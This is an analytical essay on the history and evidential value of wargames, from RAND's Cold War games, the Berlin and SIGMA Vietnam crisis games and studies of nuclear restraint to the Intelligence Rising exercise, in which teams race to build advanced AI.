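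Most of the formal models described earlier treat each country as a single player, so they cannot represent a rival that gains by keeping quiet while its opponents quarrel. The players already knew that French governments were unstable, and Goldsen wrote that the game reproduced the alliance's tensions almost too well. The game's contribution was that the players had to follow those tensions through to a decision about nuclear weapons.

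Some of the players' ideas also anticipated real events. Bloomfield lists a small Soviet withdrawal from Germany, rapid Soviet progress in technology, and a split in NATO over using force against Nasser's Egypt. Britain and France attacked Egypt in autumn 1956, against American wishes. But Bloomfield does not list the events the players expected that never happened, so we cannot calculate a success rate. He was doubtful about using games for prediction, partly because Americans playing foreigners may not react as foreigners would.

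The players never used nuclear weapons. W. Phillips Davison, who worked in the division, wrote in 1958 that they had felt a "crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in the classroom or in print, and had criticised Western leaders as timid, usually became just as cautious when they had to make the decisions themselves. Davison added that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards.

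The game's inventors made fairly modest claims for it. In 1954 Goldhamer wanted players to stop and argue about the questions that came up, even if this made the game slow. He wrote that he did not mean it as a quick and effective way to test Cold War strategies. By 1959, however, he and Speier included trying out strategies among its uses. According to Bessner's summary of their article, they thought the game taught students why governments act as they do, helped specialists connect subjects they normally studied separately, and gave players a sense of the pressure and uncertainty under which officials make decisions.

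### Realism and replicability

Robert Specht, a RAND mathematician, anticipated the trade-off that Shubik and Brewer later described: a realistic game is hard to repeat, and simplifying it enough to repeat easily leaves too much out.

In the mathematicians' game, a level 1 hydrogen-bomb attack on France always destroys half of France's capital, so an analyst can compare how two groups of players respond to the same loss. But the rules don't allow for the French cabinet to fall or for French public opinion to turn against the alliance. In the social scientists' game, the referee can bring down the cabinet. Another referee might keep it in office, so an analyst comparing two plays of that game could not tell whether the players or the referees had caused the different outcomes.

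Mood preferred fixed rules because he wanted to test war plans scientifically. He also thought a game could pool the knowledge of many experts. Specht, in a 1957 memo quoted in Real Life's *Command and Control*, wrote that the value of a game lay in teaching the players to think carefully about all the resources they had, rather than in predicting the future or testing a plan.

The mathematicians' game had fixed rules, but people chose the moves, so the rounds played out differently. One round began with hydrogen bombs, while another took about two years of game time to reach a nuclear war.

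The mathematicians' game was still played by people who bargained, threatened and bribed, although Helmer hoped to make it more than a game. Nobody solved it for an equilibrium, and with nineteen countries and so many possible moves, probably nobody could have in 1955. Comparing the two Cold War Games can therefore show something about how rigid and free play differ, but not how people's choices differ from the solution of a formal model.

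### Did realism produce restraint?

Nuclear war was bad for everyone in both games, so Emery reasons that players who cared only about their own side's survival would have shown restraint in both. Because only one game produced restraint, he infers that something besides self-interest was at work, and he thinks it was emotion. In his account, the realism of the social scientists' game led players to imagine what their decisions would do to other people, which engaged their moral intuitions, even though the surviving records of both games contain no explicit moral arguments.

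Emery takes part of this explanation from Aristotle, who held that good judgement comes from weighing the circumstances of a particular case rather than applying a general rule. He takes the other part from David Hume, who thought we care about other people's suffering because we feel some of it ourselves. Emery concedes that self-interest is "equally, if not more, plausible" as an explanation of restraint in a single game, so his case depends on the contrast between the two games.

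That contrast supports his conclusion only if self-interest favored the same choice in both games, and it may not have. Under the 1955 table, a player who struck first lost less than one who waited, and both players knew the most they could lose. In the social scientists' game, nobody knew how bad a nuclear war would be, and the referees could decide that it had destroyed both sides. A completely selfish player might reasonably attack in the mathematicians' game but hold back in the social scientists'.

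The social scientists' rules also made a nuclear attack harder to order. A referee could reject the move if it didn't fit the country's past behaviour. No government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so telling players to act like their governments was close to telling them not to use one. This applies less to the American team, which was free to choose its own strategy, so its restraint is better evidence for Emery. In the fourth round, though, the Soviet team gave the Americans little reason to consider a nuclear attack.

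Bloomfield warned that the choice of problem could decide the result. A game that starts with a crisis over a place like Berlin may end in the first five minutes if one side has no real alternative to using its strategic forces. He also found that such a crisis need not lead to war if the teams faithfully imitate their governments. His experience suggests that telling players to imitate governments can produce restraint without relying much on the players' emotions.

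The players also differed. The social scientists recruited area specialists and diplomats, while the mathematicians had one political scientist. The social scientists designed their game to be slow, with plenty of time for discussion, which could make people more careful whether or not the game affected them emotionally. It also had no rule for accidental or unauthorised launches, so a nuclear war could start only if a team chose it.

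Four rounds is also a very small sample. If each round had an even chance of going nuclear, all four would avoid it about 6% of the time, and both full-length rounds would avoid it 25% of the time. Several people took part in more than one round, so the effective sample is even smaller than four.

Almost all the evidence about the players' emotions comes from the social scientists. Davison was describing his own division's work, and no similar account exists of how the mathematicians' players felt. Goldhamer and Speier thought the players felt such pressure partly because they took their roles so seriously. Their seriousness may have had as much to do with the people as with the game's design.

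A game doesn't have to be realistic to provoke strong feelings. Specht called playing wargames "traumatic", and Real Life argues that even abstract games with cardboard pieces can have this effect. Emery himself describes Jim Lipp, a RAND analyst who calculated that using a hydrogen bomb in Europe would kill nearly two million people at best. Lipp almost vomited and asked to leave the project, though he had only the numbers in front of him.

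Davison's observation about cautious players is stronger evidence than the contrast between the two games, because it compares the same people inside and outside a game. It suggests that people may recommend a risk they would not take themselves. A formal model would leave this out if the analyst inferred a government's payoffs from what its advisers write. But Davison does not say how many players changed, and some may have grown cautious because colleagues and diplomats were watching.

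To test whether realism made the difference, RAND would have needed similar players to play the same crisis under both sets of rules, and there is no sign that anyone there tried this. The mathematicians' work led to computer-based games, while the free-form game spread to MIT and the Pentagon, where organisers ran it many more times.

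## Crisis games at MIT and the Pentagon, 1958–1972

Lincoln Bloomfield, drawing on RAND's experience, ran MIT's first large free-form game in the autumn of 1958, and the Pentagon adopted the method soon after. By 1972 American officials had played through at least two dozen crises this way, and some of the players also advised the president during real crises. RAND's four rounds were too few to show whether realistic play makes people cautious about nuclear weapons. The later games provide a larger sample, and a series about Vietnam seemed to predict the war's course.

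### The MIT games

The 1958 game lasted three days at Endicott House. Senior scholars and officials faced a crisis that began with a coup against the regime in Poland. RAND had used three governments, but Bloomfield used ten teams, with the most players on the American, Soviet and Eastern European teams. Because he expected the dispute to reach the United Nations, he also set up teams that each played a group of countries in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The teams sat so close together that foreign ministers walked in and out of one another's offices and finished several negotiations unrealistically quickly.

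A deterrence theorist would have expected the two superpowers to avoid a war over Poland, and they did. The theory did not address the diplomacy at the United Nations, which took up much of the game's design.

In 1958, some students in Bloomfield's games anticipated that French settlers and soldiers in Algeria would rebel. The umpires doubted this was plausible, but it then happened. Umpires who reject implausible moves, as RAND's referees did, can therefore reject a correct forecast. In another game, Bloomfield cast a strongly anti-American foreign student as the American secretary of state, and the student finished with grudging admiration for the real one. This resembles the change RAND's players reported in themselves, but it is a single anecdote.

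Bloomfield also suggested checking a game's results by running the same game several times at once, giving the same problem to an ordinary planning committee, and having one "mad genius in a closet" work on it alone. In 1964 the American government unintentionally did part of this, with Vietnam as the problem.

### Schelling's Berlin games

On 13 August 1961 East Germany began to build a wall around West Berlin, where American, British and French troops were stationed deep inside communist territory. Nine days later Nitze (1961), an assistant secretary of defence, circulated *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, a plan for a secret weekend game about the crisis. He wanted players from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. He gave the game the cover name "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning" because he thought a leak could do great damage.

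Nitze's list of possible participants included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, along with Henry Kissinger and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson. It also included Jeffrey Kitchen, who had played for the United States in RAND's fourth round. The archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) confirms that officials from all three institutions played from 8 to 11 September. A second game followed at Camp David, the presidential retreat, at the end of the month.

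The design came from Bloomfield, his colleague Max Millikan and the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used it the year before for an imaginary crisis in the Middle East. RAND then adapted it to Berlin. Play followed the usual free-form pattern, with about four people on the Soviet team, Red, and four on the American team, Blue. The scenario began with a military step imminent or already under way. After four moves, each team read the other's papers. Red, Blue and Control separately judged how the crisis would probably end, then discussed it together.

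The Berlin teams were to find the best strategy that fitted their side's objectives, whereas most of RAND's players had to do what their governments would do. The aim was to explore what each side could do. If the Berlin teams held back, it was not simply because they had been told to imitate cautious governments.

A veteran of the Berlin games of the early 1960s, interviewed by the broadcaster WGBH, had expected it to be easy to push the teams to the edge of nuclear war, but the players held back. The organisers of one early game planned to study the headquarters of the American bomber force because they thought the war would reach that level almost at once. After many games, little had happened there. Control, the group running the games, fed both teams false information about each other but rarely managed to provoke them.

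The result is more convincing because the adjudicators, who can push a game towards the ending they want, were pushing towards war. The veteran explained their failure by saying that high officials were cautious people who would not do something in a game that they considered reckless in life, and that they assumed Soviet leaders were the same. Russians were not playing Red, so neither explanation is evidence about Soviet behaviour. If they had been, only the first could have been evidence.

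A typical scenario started with an uprising in East Germany. Soviet troops moved in, and the Western garrisons, about 7,000 Americans and 5,000 or 6,000 British and French, needed rescue or reinforcement. Each side then tried to arrange matters so that the other had to choose between backing down and making the next dangerous move. Game theorists call this situation chicken. With invented payoffs, American first, it looks like this:

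| | Soviets back down | Soviets stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Americans back down** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Americans stand firm** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each side wants to stand firm if the other will yield, but a clash is the worst result for both. The table has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice, and in both, one side stands firm while the other backs down. The RAND game about AGI had the same structure when a second country's acceleration added enough further danger.

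A deterrence model of this kind would have predicted that the players would avoid nuclear war, and that they would manoeuvre as Schelling's own theory of bargaining described. But the table cannot show which side will yield, and it omits several things that mattered to the players. They believed that American and Soviet soldiers must never shoot at each other, so Red preferred to send East German troops. They also found that speed often mattered more than the size of the force. A platoon might be enough if it arrived within a day, but a later response might need a company or more.

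In another game, American, British, French and German players tried out a plan that divided a crisis into stages, with decisions agreed in advance for each stage. After two and a half days they concluded that the plan had mainly shifted their arguments from what to do next to which stage they were in. An agreement to stop AI development at some level of danger could lead to similar arguments over whether that level had been reached.

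Nitze's paper warned players not to take the course of events too seriously, because a game had too many arbitrary elements to predict an outcome or test a policy. Games were useful as practice in reading an enemy's intentions and signalling one's own. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, John McNaughton of the Pentagon remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He was comparing the experience of the crisis with that of playing the games, not claiming that the games had predicted anything.

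### Why players avoided nuclear weapons

Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) studied the declassified records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of them. The records include long discussions in which players explained their decisions, and Pauly searched these for five kinds of reason. The counts below come from Ludvik's *Article Review 120* (2019). A game can appear in several rows.

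| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | What players talked about | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| Practicality | No military need for them | 9 |
| Reputation | Damage to their standing | 8 |
| Ethics | Moral objections | 3 (2 elsewhere in the review) |
| Precedent | Setting a dangerous example | 1 |

Deterrence theory explains the top row. In the theory's simplest form, a government attacks only if the gain is greater than the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage. If victory is worth 10 and nuclear retaliation would do 1,000 in damage, even a 2% chance of retaliation makes the expected loss 20, so attacking isn't worthwhile. The theory therefore predicts restraint towards the Soviet Union under almost any reasonable assumptions.

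But some of the 26 games involved opponents without nuclear weapons, where retaliation was a smaller worry. In a game called DETEX, the designers made small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, but the American players still did not see how using them would deter further attacks. A calculation based only on fear of retaliation would have predicted less reluctance. An analyst could represent practicality as a lower gain and reputation as an extra loss, but would first have to know that they mattered.

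Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, finds a similar gap in written scenarios for nuclear war, which usually begin after a leader has decided to use the weapons. They can describe what happens next in great technical detail without explaining why anyone would make that decision, whereas in a free-form game a player has to make it.

Ludvik admires the study but has several objections. The players knew their choices would have no real consequences. He finds roughly a quarter of the coding decisions debatable, including the one for DETEX, which Pauly classed as ambiguous although the players seemed to be discussing practicality. Deterrence was the only reason given in five games, and practicality was the only reason given in one, a 1964 game about Vietnam. The other reasons always appeared in combination, so the records cannot show that any of those reasons would have been enough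 alone.

Ludvik also asks whether it is surprising in every game that no one used nuclear weapons. The appendix to Pauly's article describes the first game only as a "Poland crisis", and Ludvik notes that NATO only watched when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. The 1958 game, as Bloomfield describes it, involved a coup in Poland and ten teams preparing for the United Nations, so few people would have expected a nuclear strike. Counting such a game alongside DETEX makes the total of 24 games without nuclear use seem more impressive than it is.

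The small number of moral arguments is harder to interpret. Ludvik takes it as evidence that few policymakers felt a moral taboo against nuclear weapons. But according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, defence intellectuals of the period largely kept moral language out of their professional discussions. An official horrified by a nuclear strike might therefore have argued that it was impractical.

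### The effect of the players and the audience

Pauly found that officials and officers were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. If that finding holds, a game with students in the main roles could make governments look more reckless than they are. The comparison does not show why the officials were more cautious, since they also knew more about the weapons, were older, and had careers to protect.

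In a survey of participants in games of this kind, 50 of 77 respondents (64.9%) described their involvement as extreme or intense. This makes it less likely that they treated the exercise as a joke. But people who enjoyed a game may be more willing to answer questions about it, and someone can be absorbed in a game and still decide differently in real life.

Officials may also restrain themselves because others are watching, so their caution might be a performance. A colonel in a Pentagon game would have to order a nuclear attack in front of colleagues and perhaps a future boss, and the order would go into a written record. Testing this explanation would require similar officials to play the same crisis with and without an audience, and Pauly's records contain no such comparison.

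The objection is somewhat weaker because real crises have an audience too. A president's advisers know that the president and their own rivals will remember what they recommend. Michaels notes that some players in Pauly's games avoided nuclear weapons because they thought the president opposed using them, and a real adviser would also take the president's view into account. An audience is more misleading when the real decision-maker would act alone, or when the players want to impress people who would have no influence over the decision.

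What the audience approves of also matters. In the Pentagon's Vietnam games, officials bombed North Vietnam heavily in front of colleagues, many of whom favoured bombing at the time. Being watched may therefore make players conventional rather than cautious.

### The SIGMA games

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, had their own gaming agency. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes SIGMA, a series of games the agency ran from 1962 to 1967. Almost a thousand hours of work went into each game. In the first game, the communist team said it meant to win even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to be trying not to lose. The organisers concluded that any American troops sent into such a war would stay for some time.

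In early 1964 Walt Rostow, a senior State Department official, argued that a credible threat to bomb North Vietnam's factories would make its leaders restrain the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. He reasoned that Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, was no longer "a guerrilla fighter with nothing to lose". His argument applied deterrence theory to a government that was already fighting, and predicted that Hanoi would stop once the threatened damage exceeded what it hoped to win.

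The Joint War Games Agency examined the idea in SIGMA I-64, which ran from 6 to 9 April 1964. Its *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) records three teams of about fifteen people, two moves and free adjudication. Most players were officers between lieutenant colonel and brigadier general, or civilians of similar rank.

Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* gives an eyewitness account of the game. The American Blue team, which included firm believers in air power, escalated the bombing. North Vietnam took heavy damage and sent more troops south. By the end, the Americans could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or start to withdraw and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, angrily claimed that someone had rigged the game.

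Ford and another CIA participant made the opposite complaint to their director. They thought many players had too readily assumed that bombing the North would weaken the Viet Cong, whose main sources of strength were in the South, and that the game understated opposition from Congress, the American public and other countries. If they were right, bombing failed in the game even though some of the assumptions favoured it.

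The players in SIGMA II-64 that September were more senior, and included LeMay, Bundy and Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The game also ended in stalemate. Robert Myers, a CIA participant, concluded that even five American divisions would not change the situation much.

Rostow's reasoning can be correct even if his estimate of Hanoi's priorities is wrong. Suppose North Vietnam's leaders value their industry at 10 and control of the whole country at 100. They should then keep fighting even if bombing destroys every factory, as long as they think their chance of winning is above 10%. An analyst who chose these numbers would have predicted the outcome of the SIGMA games without running them. But the calculation leaves out how each failed escalation made it more embarrassing for Blue to stop.

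The games did not reveal Hanoi's priorities either. Americans played the North Vietnamese, and intelligence officers, who were already pessimistic about bombing, were well represented in all three teams of SIGMA I-64. The game's result therefore reflected their existing opinion of how Hanoi would behave.

### Why policy did not change

In February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and within a month the United States was bombing the North and had landed 3,500 Marines at Danang. The previous spring, Undersecretary of State George Ball had cited the game SIGMA I-64 when he asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering a tactic that had just failed in it. Ford writes in a later history for the CIA that Ball apparently never got an answer.

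Several people who disliked the results attacked the method. LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to air power. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought they emphasised human emotion over rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

Johnson might not have learned much about bombing from the SIGMA games. In a cable of 30 December 1964, quoted in the CIA history, he wrote that he had "never felt that this war will be won from the air". He concluded that he needed more soldiers on the ground. The games had produced warnings about that too, but no attractive alternative. Officials who believed that a defeat in Vietnam would bring down one Asian government after another could accept every finding in SIGMA and still choose to fight. At a Hoover Institution panel (2024), the historian Mark Moyar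 argued that Johnson expected the war to be awful and the alternative to be worse.

Accounts of the games' influence on individual players also conflict. Schneider and Ganz report that the games reduced CIA director John McCone's confidence in strategic bombing. But according to the CIA history, McCone argued in May 1964, a month after SIGMA I-64, that air attacks on North Vietnam might be decisive. He attended only one session of SIGMA II-64, and a former assistant recalled that he "hated all war games". Ball did become a leading critic of the bombing, but he had reasons besides the games, including his work on a study of the limited effects of Allied bombing in Germany.

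### Did the games predict the war?

The SIGMA games predicted that bombing would fail, that North Vietnam would match each escalation, and that the war would become long and unpopular in the United States. According to the Hoover Institution, they also predicted a force of up to 500,000 Americans, a level the United States reached by the end of 1967, and correctly dated the bombing campaign and the Marine landing.

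The match in dates deserves less credit than the rest. In SIGMA II-64, the player acting as president sent in a Marine force on 26 February 1965, and Johnson sent a similar one ten days later, on 8 March. This is one close date among the game's many events. Several of the players were also helping to plan the real war, so any match between their moves and the government's later actions partly reflects their own plans.

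The game more plausibly predicted the failure of bombing. Ball's question to Rusk shows that officials understood this result before the campaign began, so it was not a product of hindsight. The United States then did roughly what Blue had done, which gave the prediction a fair test. The warning about China had no such test because the United States did not expand the war in the way the players feared.

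Even so, a game that matched later events means little unless we also count the games that didn't. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965), senior or cabinet-level games usually took place three or four times a year. At that rate there would have been about 20 between 1962 and 1967, in addition to working-level games such as SIGMA I-64. Historians and journalists often discuss the Vietnam games. Hardly anyone mentions the Berlin games in which East Germans rose up and Western troops fought their way along the motorway, because nothing like that happened.

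A close match between a game and a later event can be misleading, because with enough games at least one match is likely even if games have no special power to predict. If each of Pauly's 26 games had only a 10% chance of closely resembling some later event, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 94%. At 5% per game, it would still be 74%.

Schneider and Ganz report the same finding across SIGMA games with different scenarios and players, which makes the series stronger evidence than one lucky prediction. But the games were not independent, because one agency ran them all, American officials played both sides, and those who played in 1965 or later already knew a good deal about how the bombing was going. Schneider told the Hoover audience that games shouldn't be judged by whether they predict the future, and that they are more useful for showing what people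 believed and how they reasoned.

It is fairer to compare SIGMA with other forecasts of the same campaign. In March 1964, a few weeks before the first of that year's games, a small group under Robert Johnson of the State Department answered Rostow's question with an ordinary written study. In about two weeks it concluded that bombing would fail, that the North would escalate in return, and that the United States would find it hard to back out. This is close to the comparison Bloomfield had wanted, and the group's forecast was as good as the game's.

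The official intelligence estimate of October 1964, issued after both games, was that gradually increasing air attacks would probably lead Hanoi to suspend its military attacks in the South for a time. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and expected Hanoi's attacks to increase, which they did. The games' results were therefore more accurate than the government's formal estimate, and they matched what a few well-informed people had predicted in writing.

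## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of companies and states racing to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Three of its facilitators have reported on 43 games, a larger sample than RAND's four rounds or the 26 nuclear crisis games that Pauly studied. In their account, companies almost always raced, and no team that had built the most advanced kind of AI withheld it because of safety concerns. But the facilitators had also designed the game, and several of its rules made these results more likely.

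### From free play to fixed rules

In 2017, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, it "did not end well". Avin developed the exercise further with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, and it remained a free-form game for two years.

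*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 early events with 3 to 70 participants. Players chose their own roles and could try anything. The organisers asked them to be realistic but not too conservative, so about one in ten of their actions was supposed to be something they thought only 10% likely. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and Chinese plans for a small city on Mars. Someone had apparently built AGI, and sources gave it a 25% to 75% chance of being safe.

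The stories varied so much that the designers struggled to see patterns in them, and each result depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about AI. In 2019 the designers spent five days in Oxford writing rules for research and fixing the roles. They revised the rules in February 2020, began testing an online version that April, and returned to in-person games in 2022. The new rules made the games more consistent but also settled more of each story in advance.

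(A 2026 documentary, also called *Intelligence Rising*, shows a wargame that the British Council (2026) credits to a different designer, Marc Warner.)

### How the game works

Four teams represent the United States, China and one large technology company from each country, usually either Alphabet or Microsoft and either Tencent or Baidu. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers two years. A game has four to six turns and lasts about four hours.

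Every team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. Each turn, a team takes two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of, and may keep one secret. It also divides its "AI talent" among research projects. Teams commit to their choices without seeing each other's, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries must come before others. One branch covers language and knowledge of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. Discoveries unlock products and capabilities that bring a team money or power, but many of these also raise "concerns", such as disinformation. Unaddressed concerns lower a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10.

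At the fourth and last level, a team can build either AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of more specialised systems. The designers call both radically transformative AI.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, gives two ways to win. A team can develop transformative AI safely, or it can keep one of its powers three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if a team develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

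Near the end of the game, the facilitator may run a "defection check" after teams sign a treaty, asking each party in secret whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties put a lot of effort into verification. When a team completes transformative AI, the facilitator nearly always asks whether it wants to deploy the system or wait. If the team deploys, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe.

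### One turn

Suppose Alphabet publicly assigns three units of talent to a general language model on the first turn. In the 2019 rules, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project, and a 5 or a 6 is a success, according to the slides. If one success is enough, Alphabet's chance of succeeding is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

The American government offers more visas to AI researchers and asks Alphabet to agree on a joint strategy. China publicly proposes talks on AI safety and secretly orders its hackers to break into Alphabet. Tencent funds university scholarships to attract talent and starts work on its own language model.

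The facilitator rolls the dice, and Alphabet succeeds. It gains a unit of talent and can now develop a text-writing product, worth a point of budget, or automated propaganda, worth a point of soft power. The facilitator gives China four dice for the break-in, which amounts to an 80% chance of success, and it succeeds too. Only the Chinese players learn that they have a copy of Alphabet's work.

On the second turn, Alphabet releases its writing product and disinformation spreads. Stability drops from 7 to 6. The American team must decide whether to spend one of its two actions on the problem. Meanwhile, Alphabet now has a fourth unit of talent and starts on the next level of the tree, with an 80% chance of success.

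### Three facilitators' recollections

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI. The facilitators ran the other 38 for existing groups, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups and four AI companies. These games usually had 8 to 12 players. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

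Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran all the games, sometimes together. The team encouraged them to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured, but they did so for only 17 games. Before the study, Alexander Saeri, the only author who had run none of the games, summarised each facilitator's forms and gave him the summary. Each facilitator then separately listed the insights and recurring behaviour he remembered, and the three met to sort their notes into groups.

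Phrases such as "in most games" therefore describe impressions rather than counts. For 26 games the facilitators relied on memory, helped in some cases by a report they had written for a client. Dramatic endings are easier to remember than dull ones, so the facilitators may have overestimated how often players attacked each other. They had also swapped lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Their claim that no team gave up a likely victory to keep the world safe is probably more reliable, because such a choice would have been hard to forget.

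### Companies race ahead of governments

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a race between the companies almost always develops when research is public. The companies poach each other's researchers and favour discoveries that will speed up later research. They spend a lot of time telling governments that AI safety is important, but then often neglect it until transformative AI is close, or try to get governments to pay for it.

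The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Under the rules in the slides, every team must also assign all its talent each turn, so a company cannot leave its researchers idle. Since some discoveries bring in more talent, a company that falls behind has trouble catching up. But the technology tree includes safety projects, and a company could have put all its researchers on them, so neglecting safety was more clearly the players' own choice than racing was.

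Government teams mostly reacted to problems that companies had already caused. Even when companies were close to automating work on a large scale, some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules. Stability often fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

But a team with two actions every two years will be slow whoever plays it. The designers wanted attention to be scarce, as it is in real governments, but a real government can regulate an industry, negotiate a treaty and fight an election at the same time. The facilitators also noticed that government players often struggled to think of effective regulations. This difficulty is more informative than the slowness because players could propose any policy they liked, although few of them were regulators.

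In most games, states also raced through companies, by funding them, buying their services or partnering with them. In a large minority, states tried to compete directly, which often meant nationalising a company. The rules gave companies the advantage in research, so a state that wanted advanced AI had little alternative to working through a company or taking one over.

The Chinese government and company cooperated more closely than the rules required. The facilitators introduced them as separate teams, but their players usually sat at the same table and planned their moves together. American companies were more likely than Chinese ones to deceive their government. Both patterns reflect how the players imagined the two countries.

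The facilitators also report that full nationalisation was acceptable in China but not in the West. This was partly their own decision, because they made an American team that tried to nationalise a company pass an extra check, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company.

### Theft and attacks on the leader

Players very often stole AI systems or the secrets behind them. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft on the last turn could suddenly make them equal.

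In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Many attacks were cyber operations, but some were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories. This slowed Western companies but did not stop AI development.

The victory conditions make such attacks attractive. A player who only wants to win gets nothing if a rival builds AI, whether that AI is safe or destroys the world, so an attack with even a small chance of success is better than waiting to lose. Armstrong and colleagues would call this indifference an enmity of 1. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that the game is implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is another's loss. A real government in second place would still have a country to run, and might well prefer living with a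 rival's AI to starting a war.

The facilitators think fear that the leader would permanently impose its values on everyone also motivated the runner-up. They concluded that a good outcome often requires the United States and China to guarantee each other's independence before either of them deploys transformative AI. In the Abraham game, such a guarantee would raise the payoff for coming second and so reduce the first-mover advantage. No rule in Intelligence Rising gives points for independence, so the victory conditions alone cannot explain this fear. The fear suggests that a formal model should not treat the payoff for second place as fixed, because the leader can change it by making a promise the runner-up believes.

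### Teams that finish together

Most formal models of an AI race have a single winner, but in Intelligence Rising several teams often completed transformative AI on the last turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64% with two teams and 51% with three.

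The length of the turns probably produced many of these ties. Two teams that would have finished eighteen months apart can finish on the same two-year turn, which erases a lead that would matter enormously in a real race. Last-minute thefts caused more ties, and the facilitator sometimes introduced a breakthrough as an independent discovery. These games are therefore weak evidence that a real race would end in a tie, though they show how a tie might affect the overall risk.

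### Broken treaties

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly in only a few games. In those games, the defection check usually found at least one cheater with substantial research capacity.

The facilitators' finding is compatible with most parties keeping their word. If each of four parties independently has a 30% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A treaty may still fail if one capable party cheats.

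The rules didn't require anyone to cheat, so the players made these decisions themselves. But the rules did make a lasting treaty difficult. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best outcomes need years of building trust, followed by strict verification. Players had half an hour to play out two years of diplomacy, and they often left negotiations until the end of the game, when no turns remained in which to punish cheating.

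Avin and colleagues found that players in the earlier games reached agreements more easily if they began cooperating early or saw a common threat, such as a dangerous technology nearing completion or a major accident. Otherwise, in almost all games, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even after previous advances had proved dangerous.

### Why nobody waited

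No team in the 43 games delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator put the choice to the deploying team in almost every game, so the players knew they could delay, and many already knew about the risks. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation. Some games ended before anyone built transformative AI, but even if only 30 reached this decision and each had a 10% chance of a delay, the chance of seeing none would be about 4%.

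The same facilitators report that pausing development before AGI frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe. This is compatible with what they report about deployment because the pause comes earlier, when no team has a finished system, turns remain, and several teams can stop together while safety research catches up. A team deciding whether to deploy already has its system, and a rival may be about to finish its own.

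The facilitators do not count the pauses, and they call them "perhaps less realistic". Teams that agreed on a pause had probably also cooperated in other ways, and that cooperation, rather than the pause, may have improved the ending.

A rough calculation shows how much the decision to deploy depends on a player's goal. Suppose a player's system has a 50% chance of being safe now and 90% after another turn of safety work. If the player waits, there is a 60% chance that a rival deploys first and ends the game, and the rival's system is also 50% likely to be safe. The table gives the player's chance of achieving their goal.

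| What the player wants | Deploy now | Wait one turn |
|---|---|---|
| To win | 50% | 36% |
| A safe outcome, whoever wins | 50% | 66% |

A player should deploy if they want to win, but wait if they mainly want humanity to survive. The pressure to deploy is greater on the last turn, because a team that waits can no longer win by building transformative AI. A player who only wants to win should then deploy even if the system has a 10% chance of being safe.

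The victory conditions therefore favoured the choice that every team made. The players could still have refused, since the organisers had asked them to act as real leaders would, and a real leader would presumably want to survive. Their choices suggest that a competitive goal and a deadline can outweigh people's existing concern about AI. It is harder to say whether a chief executive would do the same. Investors and rivals put similar pressure on a real company, but players don't suffer the consequences of destroying the world in a game. The designers could learn more by running the same ending with a rule that every team wins if anyone builds safe AI.

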